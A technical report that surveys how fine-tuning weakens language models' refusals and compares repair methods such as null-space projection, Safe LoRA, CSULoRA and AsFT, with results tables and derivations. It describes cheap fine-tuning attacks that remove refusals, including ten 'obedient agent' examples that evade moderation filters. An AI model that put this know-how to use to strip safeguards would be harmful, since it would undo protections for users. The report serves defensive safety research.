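# Protecting a Language Model's Safety During Fine-Tuning or Repairing It Afterwards

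## Why fine-tuning weakens refusals and when one can intervene

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A hospital, for instance, might fine-tune a general chatbot on patient consultations. Fine-tuning costs much less than training a model from scratch, and companies sell it as a service in which the customer uploads examples and the organisation that holds the model (the provider) runs the training. Developers train their chatbots to refuse requests for things such as malware and weapons, but even fine-tuning on unrelated examples can weaken those refusals. This report covers two kinds of remedy. One restricts how the model can change during fine-tuning, and the other leaves fine-tuning unrestricted and corrects the model afterwards.

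### Three sets of weights

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, mostly arranged in matrices. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces the base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Developers then train it on examples of requests with good answers (instruction tuning) and on human judgments of which answers are better, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a simpler related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). This produces the aligned model, which answers ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. A customer then fine-tunes the aligned model to produce a fine-tuned model.

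Each layer therefore has a base, an aligned and a fine-tuned weight matrix. The weight update, ΔW, is the fine-tuned matrix minus the aligned one, and it contains every change the customer's training made to that layer. The alignment matrix is the aligned matrix minus the base one, and several repair methods use it to estimate where the weights encode safety.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as a search for the update that makes the wanted answers most probable:

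minimise over ΔW: Σ −log p(answer | system prompt, user message; W + ΔW)

The fine-tuning loss is summed over only the customer's examples. If those are maths problems, no term in the sum grows when the model stops refusing to write malware. This explains why refusals can erode unnoticed, but not why they erode. Qi and colleagues offered two guesses: catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old behaviour, and a tension between being helpful and being harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists newer candidates. Alignment may mainly affect the first few tokens of a response, or depend on a sparse set of weights; fine-tuning may pull the model back towards its pretraining, which used far more data than alignment did; or the similarity between fine-tuning data and alignment data may matter. These could all be partly true. Most methods that protect particular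 directions assume something like the sparse-weights explanation, since they need safety to be localised in the model.

### How much refusal goes missing

Qi and colleagues (ICLR 2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They tested both models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories prohibited by the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The percentages below are the shares of responses rated 5, before and after fine-tuning.

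| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, benign instructions, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, benign instructions, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

(An epoch is one pass through the data. The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

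The bottom row is unsurprising, but the low cost of the attack is alarming. Ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 were enough to take GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88.8%. The paper became influential because of the top two rows, where nobody was attacking the model. The Llama-2 results in those rows come from Meta's own recommended recipe. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, so some of it depends on how carefully one trains.

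The effect also appears in newer models. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four such models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, on benign data for one epoch and averaged refusal rates over seven benchmarks. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model refused less than the aligned model. The size of the drop varied widely with the dataset and the model. Maths data lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44. Code data lowered it by 0.3 points on a Qwen model and by 64.5 on the smaller of two Llama models. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on code.

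Fine-tuning doesn't always leave a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at the National Research Council Canada trained models for five epochs instead of one. Harmful responses generally became more common in the first epoch or two, then less common. The two 8-billion-weight models ended about as safe as they began, and a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that started with a poor safety record became safer on several tasks. Stopping after one epoch may therefore leave some models near their least safe point.

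### Low-rank updates, projectors and null spaces

Most of this research fine-tunes with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the aligned weights W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

W* = W + ΔW, with ΔW = BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training changes only about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the aligned model. After training, one can add BA to W so that running the model takes no extra computation.

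Even an update as small as LoRA's can weaken refusals, because the rank limits how many independent directions the update can use but not which ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) compares plain LoRA with a variant that preserves refusal, fine-tuning on benign maths, medical and general-instruction data. Plain LoRA scored slightly higher on the tasks but lost much more refusal.

Choosing the directions requires subspaces and projectors. A subspace is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, such as a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. A projector is a matrix P that keeps the part of a vector inside a chosen subspace and removes the rest. Applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, so P² = P.

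Take a toy layer with two inputs and two outputs. Suppose every harmful prompt in some sample sends the layer an input (an "activation") along the first coordinate: (1, 0), (2, 0) and so on. The second coordinate, which those prompts never use, is then the null space of harmful activations. Let fine-tuning produce this ΔW, and multiply it by the projector onto that null space:

```
ΔW = | 4  1 |     P = | 0  0 |     ΔW·P = | 0  1 |
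     | 2  3 |         | 0  1 |            | 0  3 |
```

On the harmful input (1, 0), the raw update shifts the layer's output by (4, 2). The projected update shifts it by (0, 0), so the output is the same as in the aligned model. On the task input (1, 2), the raw update shifts the output by (6, 8) and the projected update shifts it by (2, 6), so the projection removes part of what the model learned. The projected update also still shifts the output by (1, 3) on a harmful prompt outside the sample, with input (1, 1), because the guarantee covers only the sample and inputs that resemble it.

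In a real layer, the unused directions don't line up with the coordinate axes, so one has to find them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, collect the harmful activations as the columns of a matrix X and compute C = XXᵀ. They then form a matrix Q whose columns are the eigenvectors of C with eigenvalue zero, which are orthogonal to every activation in the sample. The projector is P = QQᵀ. For inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0), C has a 5 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which gives the P above. One can also multiply ΔW by P on the left, which filters the layer's outputs instead of its inputs.

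These safety methods build on work in continual learning, where researchers wanted networks to learn a new task without forgetting an old one. In 2019 Farajtabar and colleagues proposed orthogonal gradient descent, which stores gradient directions from the old task and removes the part of each new training step that lies along them. A small step then leaves the old outputs nearly unchanged. Later work applied the same idea to activations. AlphaEdit, a method by Fang and colleagues for correcting individual facts in a language model, projects each edit into the null space of the knowledge it should preserve. The safety methods treat refusing harmful requests as the old task.

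*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) raises a theoretical objection to the whole approach. It argues that updates that start out orthogonal to the safety-critical directions don't stay orthogonal, because the curvature of the task loss bends the path of training back towards those directions, and that the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. This seems most worrying for methods that estimate the sensitive directions only once, at the start, and only softly discourage movement along them. The objection has less force against an exact null-space projector, because the update's output on the sampled activations is zero regardless of what values it learns or how long training lasts.

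### One constraint, two moments to impose it

Zhang and colleagues state the common goal as a constrained problem. With D for the task data, H for the harmful prompts, f for the model's response and ε for a tolerance:

minimise over Δ: task loss of the model with weights W + Δ, on D

subject to: ‖f with W + Δ (x) − f with W (x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in H

In words, the goal is to perform as well as possible on the task, under the constraint that responses to harmful prompts barely change. Nobody can list every harmful prompt, so in practice H is a sample or a stand-in computed from the weights. The constraint keeps the model close to the aligned model's behavior, so if the aligned model already complied with some harmful request, the constraint preserves that too.

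A training-time constraint acts at each step of fine-tuning, for example by deleting the forbidden part of each update or adding a penalty for it. Post-hoc repair waits for training to finish and then edits the weights, by projecting ΔW or by mixing the fine-tuned model with the aligned one. The toy layer shows why timing could matter. Suppose the task really needs the shift of (6, 8) on input (1, 2). Free training found a ΔW that delivers it, and projecting that ΔW afterwards left only (2, 6). But had training worked under the constraint from the start, it could have found this:

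```
ΔW = | 0  3 |
     | 0  4 |
```

This update gives the full (6, 8) on the task input and still nothing on (1, 0). The optimiser found another route because it was still running when the constraint applied. Post-hoc projection gets no such second chance. (If the task inputs had themselves pointed along (1, 0), neither timing would have helped, since the task and the refusals would be competing for the same direction.)

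This argument for acting early holds only in principle. Real layers have thousands of input directions, so a projection might delete very little that the task needs. Repair also lets one measure the damage before choosing how strongly to correct it, whereas the strength of a training-time method must be set in advance. Repair is quick, too. Seth and colleagues put the time for a closed-form patch at seconds and for a constrained rerun of fine-tuning at hours.

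They also compared refusal rates for a training-time method and a post-hoc patch that adds a safety direction back into the weights, using four settings chosen as illustrations. Where fine-tuning had barely hurt the model, the patch reached a refusal rate of 96.7%, against 93.7% for the training-time method. In the three settings with more damage, the training-time method's rate was much higher, for instance 93.6% against 72.8% on legal data. These are again single runs, and the comparison is slightly uneven because the training-time method starts from the aligned model, while the patch is applied to a damaged one.

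Developers can also act earlier, by hardening the aligned model before any customer fine-tunes it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested two such defences, Vaccine and RepNoise, in *Panacea*. When 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, models with these defences gave harmful responses to 55.2% and 54.0% of malicious instructions, respectively, compared with 67.0% for an undefended model. The defences helped somewhat, but they left many harmful responses for later stages to prevent.

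### Clean data, contaminated data and users who hold the weights

When the fine-tuning data is clean, meaning it contains no harmful examples, the customer and the provider want the same thing. The task doesn't require weaker refusals, so any weakening is accidental. This is the easiest case both for methods that protect safety during fine-tuning and for methods that repair it afterwards.

Contaminated data contain some harmful examples, perhaps added deliberately or left in because nobody checked. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and varied the share of harmful examples. Harmful responses rose from 5.2% with clean data to 27.5% with 5% contamination, 45.8% with 10% and 67.0% with 20%. The constraint is harder to satisfy with such data because some of the training examples teach the model to answer harmful requests, so lowering the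 loss conflicts directly with keeping the refusals. A method that does well on clean data may therefore fail on contaminated data.

Qi and colleagues found that filtering the data before fine-tuning was inadequate. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17% of their 100 harmful instructions. None of the filters they tried caught their ten "obedient agent" examples, which contained no harmful text but trained the model to call itself absolutely obedient.

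A user who has the weights, as with any openly released model, can leave out the constraint, skip the repair, or fine-tune a repaired model again. Both kinds of method are still useful to careful users, but they offer no protection against someone who wants a harmful model, because that person decides whether to apply them. A provider that keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning through an API can require these methods. But this advantage is smaller than it looks. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, warned in a policy brief that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

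### Reading safety and task gain together

Papers in this field use "harmful score" for two different measures of safety. For Wang and colleagues, it is the percentage of responses that a moderation model judges harmful. For Qi and colleagues, it is GPT-4's mean rating of the responses from 1 to 5. Percentages and mean ratings can give quite different impressions of the same model. Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca had a mean rating of 1.79, which seems mild, but 16.1% of its responses got the worst rating. Attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests, plain or disguised, that the model answers instead of refusing. It can differ from a harmful score because a model can answer a dangerous question harmlessly and because automatic judges make errors.

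Task accuracy is the fine-tuned model's score on held-out examples of its task. Customers care about the gain, which is this accuracy minus the aligned model's score before fine-tuning. A low harmful score means little without the gain, because a provider could return the aligned model untouched and keep every refusal, with a gain of zero. Wang and colleagues tried a nearly as crude method, adding random noise to the fine-tuned weights. The harmful score fell as the noise grew, but at the strongest setting accuracy on the maths problems was 0.7%, compared with about 16% without noise. Seth and colleagues found that SCRUB, a published repair method, reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero.

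A customer who checks only a fine-tuned model's task accuracy can miss a large loss of safety. In Wang and colleagues' contamination test, harmful responses rose from 5.2% to 67.0% while maths accuracy fell only from 16.4% to 15.2%. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports a similar result with benign data in nine languages. Compliance with adversarial prompts rose as much as four-fold in some settings, without a corresponding change in general capability scores.

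## Safe LoRA projects a finished adapter towards the alignment matrix

Safe LoRA (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) repairs an adapter after training has finished. It needs no data or further training, only the base weights, the aligned weights and the adapter, which anyone working with an open model usually has. It compares the base and aligned models to estimate what alignment changed, finds the layers where the adapter departs most from that change, and replaces the adapter's updates in those layers.

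### From the alignment matrix to the replaced layers

The method starts from each layer's alignment matrix (aligned minus base weights), written V. The hypothesis is that fine-tuning makes a model unsafe where its updates deviate from V. (V also contains everything else that instruction tuning taught the model, so it may not be specific to safety.) The next step builds a projector from V:

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

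This is the standard formula for projecting onto the column space of V, the set of all outputs V can produce. Left-multiplying a layer's update ΔW by Ĉ should restrict the update's outputs to that space.

Projecting every layer would cost task performance, so the method checks how far projection would turn each update:

cosine = ⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖_F · ‖ĈΔW‖_F)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, measures a matrix's length as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means that projection leaves the direction of the update unchanged. Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with ĈΔW in each layer where the cosine falls below a threshold τ, and keeps ΔW in the others. It can instead make this replacement in the K layers with the lowest cosines, for a fixed K.

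The threshold τ determines how many of the adapter's layers Safe LoRA replaces with their projections. Hsu and colleagues applied LoRA to the query and value matrices in each of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 32 blocks, 64 layers in total. With τ at 0.35, the method replaced 7 of them, or about 11%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they had to replace about 35% of the layers, which they attribute to the model's weaker alignment. Later papers haven't settled on one threshold. *SaLoRA* (2025) keeps 0.35 in its comparison, while *SafeMERGE* (2025) tunes the threshold between 0.1, which replaces very little, and 1.0, which replaces nearly everything.

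Because inverting VᵀV is slow, Hsu and colleagues introduced a faster substitute:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F

Generating C took 0.0086 seconds on an H100 GPU, against 2.17 seconds for the exact projector, Ĉ. If those times are per layer, even Ĉ would need only a little over two minutes for an adapter with 64 layers, compared with half a second for C. But C also gave better results. On a model fine-tuned on purely harmful examples, it brought the mean harmfulness rating (1 to 5, judged by GPT-4) down to 1.055, against 1.18 for Ĉ. The model's score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, was 6.34 with C and 5.96 with Ĉ. It would be odd for an approximation to beat the exact version, but the algebra suggests that C isn't really an approximation of Ĉ.

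### What the two matrices do to an update

The derivations in this part follow from the formulas; Hsu and colleagues don't make them. Start with the exact projector. Llama-2-7B's query and value matrices are square, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so V is square too. For a square V, the inverse of VᵀV exists only if V itself has an inverse, and in that case

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V · V⁻¹ · (Vᵀ)⁻¹ · Vᵀ = I

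If V is invertible, its columns span the whole output space, so the projector is the identity matrix and removes nothing. Every layer then has a cosine of exactly 1, so none falls below the threshold and Safe LoRA returns the adapter unchanged. V is the difference between two trained matrices, so it will almost always be invertible, if only because of small random variation in the entries.

The projector is also the identity in most layers with fewer outputs than inputs. VᵀV has no inverse in these layers, but one can use the pseudoinverse instead, as *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does with the same projector. The result is the identity if the rows of V are linearly independent. The projector removes part of the adapter's update only if V has more outputs than inputs or its rows are otherwise linearly dependent.

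But the exact projector that Hsu and colleagues computed can't have been the identity matrix, because they measured a harmfulness of 1.18, and the identity would have left it at plain LoRA's 4.66. V may have been so close to singular that numerical error dominated the inverse, or the code may have dropped V's weakest directions. In either case, the result would depend on details that the formula leaves out.

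The substitute C does change a square layer, but it isn't a projector. Take a toy alignment matrix and the ΔW from the earlier toy layer:

```
V = | 0.4   0  |     C = | 0.32   0   |     C·ΔW = | 1.28  0.32 |
    |  0   0.3 |         |  0    0.18 |            | 0.36  0.54 |
```

Here ‖V‖_F is 0.5, so C is VVᵀ divided by 0.5. Because V is invertible, the exact projector would return ΔW unchanged, but C multiplies the first row by 0.32 and the second by 0.18. The result points in almost the same direction as ΔW, with a cosine of 0.97, but has only 27% of the length. Applying C again would shrink it further, whereas applying an exact projector a second time changes nothing. Doubling V also doubles C, even though the column space stays the same.

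More generally, any matrix V has a set of perpendicular output directions, each with a strength s (its singular value). C multiplies the part of the update along each direction by s²/‖V‖_F. These multipliers add up to ‖V‖_F, so for a square V their average equals the root-mean-square size of V's entries, which is roughly how much alignment changed a typical weight. Suppose this change is 0.001 in a layer with 4,096 rows and columns. An update spread evenly over all directions would then nearly vanish. The part along a single direction would avoid shrinking only if that direction accounted for at least about a quarter of the sum of V's squared entries. Updates concentrated in V's strongest directions would keep more of their size.

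A related problem is that the cosine test ignores length. If ΔW in the toy layer changed only the second row, C would multiply the whole update by 0.18 and the cosine would be 1. The test would then leave the layer unchanged, even though the update lies entirely along V's weaker direction. With C in place of Ĉ, a low cosine shows that an update mixes strong and weak directions of V, but not that it avoids V.

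The rationale may be part of the trouble. Hsu and colleagues describe V as a safety-related vector in the space of all weight matrices. Projecting an update onto that one vector would give (⟨V, ΔW⟩/‖V‖_F²)·V, a multiple of V, and discard the rest of the update. Neither Ĉ nor C performs that operation. The method might still work well, but the geometric argument doesn't explain why.

### Results on harmful, mixed and benign data

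Hsu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of fine-tuning data:

- 100 purely harmful examples.
- 1,000 dialogues with summaries, mixed with the same 100 harmful examples.
- About 50,000 benign instructions from Alpaca.

The Safe LoRA paper compares its method with plain LoRA and with two methods that mix safety examples into the training data. SafeInstr adds harmful requests paired with safe answers. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (BEA) adds safety examples that contain a secret trigger, which the provider includes in the prompt when the model is in use. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each cell shows mean harmfulness (1 to 5), then utility. Utility is the MT-Bench score for the harmful and Alpaca sets. For the summaries, it is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

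| Method | Harmful only | Summaries + harmful | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, no fine-tuning | 1.058 / 6.31 | 1.058 / 34% | 1.058 / 6.31 |
| Plain LoRA | 4.66 / 4.54 | 2.63 / 50.66% | 2.25 / 5.06 |
| SafeInstr | 1.064 / 5.74 | 1.32 / 50.21% | 2.04 / 5.64 |
| BEA | 1.203 / 5.87 | 1.482 / 49.89% | 2.56 / 5.37 |
| Safe LoRA | 1.055 / 6.34 | 1.297 / 49.79% | 1.09 / 5.62 |

The middle column is the most informative because only it measures a task the model learned. Safe LoRA cut harmfulness from 2.63 to 1.297 and the attack success rate from 45.45% to 8.79%, while keeping almost all of the gain in summarising. SafeInstr did about as well, with slightly more harmfulness and slightly better summaries. When the summarising data contained no harmful examples, Safe LoRA still lowered harmfulness slightly, from 1.27 to 1.061, with no loss of summary quality.

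The data-mixing methods do far worse than Safe LoRA in the Alpaca column, but they had very few safety examples to work with. Hsu and colleagues set the number of safety examples at 10% of the harmful set in every experiment, which here meant 10 examples among about 50,000. They cite the finding that SafeInstr works when safety examples make up 3% of the data, which would be about 1,500 here. The result does show an advantage of Safe LoRA, which doesn't require choosing a number of safety examples, but it doesn't show that SafeInstr would fail with a sensible number.

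In the Alpaca column, plain LoRA lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.31 to 5.06, so there was no utility gain to preserve, and a repair could raise the score just by undoing the training. The attack success rates can also overstate harm, because Hsu and colleagues counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Plain LoRA on Alpaca had an attack success rate of 86.67% but a mean harmfulness score of only 2.25, so many of the responses counted as successes can't have been very harmful.

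Safe LoRA's results were weaker on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the mixed summaries, it lowered harmfulness from 1.65 to 1.268 with a ROUGE-1 of 49.04%, compared with 1.236 and 48.92% for SafeInstr. After purely harmful training, the two were about equally safe, at 1.10 and 1.11, but Safe LoRA scored 5.05 on MT-Bench and SafeInstr scored 5.82. Gemma, a Google model, was harder to repair. Safe LoRA had the lowest harmfulness of the methods tried on the mixed summaries, but it only reduced the score from 3.803 to 2.209, left an attack success rate of 32.42%, and lowered ROUGE-1 by about 3.5 points.

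Hsu and colleagues then raised the share of harmful examples among the summaries used to fine-tune Llama-2. At shares of 10%, 30% and 50%, Safe LoRA held harmfulness at 1.301, 1.233 and 1.312, with ROUGE-1 between 48.9% and 49.7%. The undefended model reached 3.915 at the highest share. But they replaced more layers as the share rose (7, 18 and 34), and a real provider wouldn't know the share in advance. These experiments can also be noisy. The undefended model scored 1.533 at a 10% share, but 2.63 in the main experiment, which had 100 harmful examples among 1,100. That gap is far larger than any difference between the defences on the same data.

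### How much of the repair could be shrinkage

If C mostly shrinks updates, replacing a layer's update with its projection nearly deletes it, and deleting every update gives back the aligned model. The harmful-only experiment closely fits this reading. Hsu and colleagues projected every layer, and the repaired model matched the original on harmfulness (1.055 and 1.058), MT-Bench (6.34 and 6.31) and attack success rate (3.03% for both). Llama-3 also ended near its starting point, with harmfulness of 1.10 against 1.097 and an MT-Bench score of 5.05 against 5.18. When they fine-tuned all of Llama-2's weights on the harmful set and multiplied the whole weight update by C, the result was again close to the original model, at 1.05 and 6.40. This is the right outcome for purely harmful data, since there was nothing worth keeping, but a provider could get it by discarding the adapter.

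Changing the unaligned model gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They rebuilt V, replacing the base model with an aligned model that they had fine-tuned on a few harmful samples. The repaired models were nearly as harmful with one version of V as with the other. Both versions may capture safety, as Hsu and colleagues suggest, or the particular directions in V may matter little as long as C is small.

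In the summary experiment, 57 of the 64 layers kept their full updates and the task gain survived, so shrinking every update can't explain the result. Nearly deleting the updates in the other seven layers could explain it. An experiment by Ao and colleagues tests this indirectly. Like Hsu and colleagues, they used dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples. They ranked layers by the distance between each update and its projection, then either deleted the updates in the ten layers with the largest distances or replaced them with their projections.

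| Model | Attack success: plain LoRA | Ten layers projected | Ten layers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25.32% | 6.73% | 6.92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.52% | 6.23% | 5.73% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.52% | 9.07% | 8.85% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 70.46% | 29.65% | 25.64% |

Deletion did as well as projection, and ROUGE-1 differed by less than one point on every model, so whatever the projection retained in those layers seems to have added little to safety or the task. The choice of layers may matter more than whether they are projected or deleted. On Llama-2, the cosine rule mostly selected layers near the beginning and end of the network, while Ao and colleagues' distance rule selected layers throughout it.

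Ao and colleagues found that attack success on Llama-2 fell from 7.93% to 6.92% as they went from five deleted layers to ten, but rose to 8.62% at twenty. If deletion simply moved the model back towards its aligned state, deleting more layers should have kept making it safer, though these differences are small and may be noise. Hsu and colleagues report that updates from harmful-only training lie further from their projections than updates from Alpaca, and take this as a sign of training in an unsafe direction. This distance would also grow with the size of an update, whatever its direction, but one would expect the Alpaca updates to be larger, since that run had about 50,000 training steps and the harmful-only run about 100.

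A simple control would help to settle the matter by multiplying the updates in the selected layers by one number, chosen to give them the same length as the projected updates. If that worked as well as C, the directions in V would contribute nothing beyond selecting the layers. Hsu and colleagues compared Safe LoRA with other defences but not with this control. Their results and those of Ao and colleagues most likely mean that removing updates accounts for most of the restored safety, and that Safe LoRA keeps the task gain because it removes updates from so few layers.

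The method also assumes a single finished adapter. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) trains a model on three tasks in a row and applies the projection only after all the training. Each later adapter is therefore trained on top of an unprojected predecessor, and the projection then changes the weights that this training depended on.

### CSULoRA attenuates instead of cutting

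Safe LoRA either replaces a layer's update or leaves it alone, whereas *CSULoRA* ("closest safe update"; Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) corrects every layer by an amount that depends on the update. It starts from the same alignment matrix, V, but keeps only the strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of the sum of V's squared singular values. Dropping the weak directions that make V invertible avoids the identity problem. CSULoRA also builds two projectors, P_L for the layer's outputs and P_R for its inputs. Both are true projectors, so the magnitude of V does not affect them.

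The two projectors split the original update, ΔW₀, into four blocks:

| Block | Formula | Inside the alignment subspace |
|---|---|---|
| LR | P_L ΔW₀ P_R | outputs and inputs |
| LR̄ | P_L ΔW₀ (I − P_R) | outputs only |
| L̄R | (I − P_L) ΔW₀ P_R | inputs only |
| L̄R̄ | (I − P_L) ΔW₀ (I − P_R) | neither |

CSULoRA then looks for a new update that stays close to the old one but has less in the last three blocks:

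minimise over ΔW: ½‖ΔW − ΔW₀‖_F² + ½ Σ λ_b ‖ΔW_b‖_F²

The sum runs over the three blocks that aren't fully aligned, ΔW_b is the part of the new update in block b, and λ_b sets the penalty for that block. The blocks are perpendicular to each other, so the problem splits into a separate one for each. The aligned block has no penalty and stays as it was. For each of the others, setting the derivative to zero gives ΔW_b − ΔW₀,b + λ_b ΔW_b = 0, where ΔW₀,b is the original block. The solution is therefore

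ΔW* = ΔW₀,LR + Σ γ_b ΔW₀,b, with γ_b = 1/(1 + λ_b)

The penalty on a block of the update is λ_b = E_b/E_ref, where E_b is the block's energy (the sum of its squared entries) and E_ref is the aligned block's energy plus 5% of the update's total energy. Suppose the aligned block holds 10% of the energy, the two mixed blocks 20% each and the last block 50%. E_ref is then 15% of the total, so each mixed block keeps 43% of its length and the last block keeps 23%. The 5% term keeps the penalties from becoming huge when the aligned block has almost no energy, so every block keeps at least 1/21 of its length.

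The corrected update may have up to twice the original rank, so a last step finds the closest matrix of the original rank and splits it into B and A. The customer gets an adapter of the same shape as before. The formula preserves the aligned block exactly, but this last step can slightly alter even that block.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method on 19,000 benign examples of following detailed instructions, mixed with 1,000 unsafe ones. Task accuracy is the average score on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys its instructions. Attack success is the share of harmful AdvBench prompts that the model didn't refuse, according to a pattern-matching detector.

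| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: task accuracy | Attack success | Gemma-3-4B: task accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 73.57% | 2.69% | 76.50% | 2.50% |
| Plain LoRA | 82.96% | 60.58% | 84.42% | 48.85% |
| Safe LoRA, τ = 0.5 | 80.89% | 62.12% | 85.06% | 4.04% |
| CSULoRA | 79.20% | 1.73% | 85.78% | 1.35% |

On Llama, CSULoRA removed essentially all of the added risk and kept 60% of the task gain. On Gemma, it also removed essentially all of the added risk and kept the whole task gain, scoring slightly above plain LoRA. Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed completely on Llama at the same threshold. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also tried τ = 0.35, which replaced very few layers and made almost no difference compared with plain LoRA. A threshold that works for one model evidently may not work for another, and CSULoRA's main practical advantage is that it doesn't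 require choosing one. It has its own fixed constants, the 95% and the 5%, but the experiments used the same values for both models.

CSULoRA had a lower attack success rate than the aligned model, but this is weak evidence that it is safer. On Llama, the difference is five responses across AdvBench's 520 prompts, from a single training run, and the detector measures refusal, not harm. The correction also shrinks the update, to less than half its original length in the example above. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared CSULoRA with five other safety methods, but not with an adapter scaled down evenly to the same length, so their results can't separate the benefit of choosing directions from that of making the update smaller.

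## AsFT uses the alignment matrix during training, and what timing alone changes

Safe LoRA projects a finished adapter towards the alignment matrix. *AsFT* (Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning; Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same matrix while the adapter is still learning. It adds a term to the training loss that penalises moving away from the change that alignment made. The two methods are the closest available pair for studying the effect of timing, although they also differ in other ways.

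### How the penalty works

Yang and colleagues call the alignment matrix, V, the alignment direction. AsFT splits each layer's update into a part along it and a part across it:

ΔW = CΔW + C⊥ΔW, with C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ and C⊥ = I − C

Training then minimises

task loss + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting it to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, and the main experiments use 1. The gradient of the penalty is 2λC⊥ΔW, so at each training step the penalty pulls the part of ΔW across V towards zero in proportion to its size, while the task loss pushes it in whichever direction lowers that loss. The penalty therefore shrinks this part but doesn't eliminate it.

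AsFT penalises all directions orthogonal to V as a proxy for harmful ones. Penalising only the harmful directions would be ideal, but they vary with the data and the model, whereas V is easy to compute.

As with Safe LoRA, this C is the identity matrix whenever V is invertible, so the exact penalty would be zero for every update. In the longer preprint, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say they replaced C with Safe LoRA's faster substitute, VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, a detail the published version omits. The substitution changes the penalty. For the toy V and ΔW used to explain Safe LoRA, ‖C⊥ΔW‖² is 0 with the exact formula and 16.6 with the substitute. The squared size of the whole update, ‖ΔW‖², is 30.

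In a real layer, the substitute probably penalises almost the whole update. (This follows from the formulas, but Yang and colleagues don't derive it.) Suppose again that alignment changed a typical weight by 0.001 in a layer with 4,096 rows and columns. The substitute then multiplies an average direction by 0.001, so C⊥ keeps 99.9% of it. Yang and colleagues report an average effective rank (the sum of the singular values divided by the largest one) of about 700 for Llama-2's alignment matrices. At that effective rank, V's strongest direction accounts for at most 0.84% of the sum of the squared singular values, and the substitute multiplies it by at most 0.034. Every direction therefore gets at least 93% of the full penalty.

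If these figures are typical, AsFT is close to adding λ‖ΔW‖², an ordinary penalty that depends on the size of the update but not on V. AsFT would behave differently in layers that alignment changed much more or whose effective rank is much lower.

### The evidence for a narrow safety basin

In 2024, Peng and colleagues moved the weights of aligned models in random directions. Safety held within a region around the original weights, which they named the safety basin, and fell sharply outside it. Yang and colleagues argue that the basin is narrow, meaning a model can move a long way along the alignment direction but only a short way across it.

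To test this, the AsFT paper fine-tunes Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 harmful examples and takes the resulting weight change as a harmful direction. It then moves the original model's weights by various amounts along V, along the harmful direction and along mixtures of the two, and counts how many of 80 harmful AdvBench prompts the model fails to refuse. It repeats this for two other models. The table shows how far the weights could move, in relative units, before safety failed.

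| Model | Along V | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

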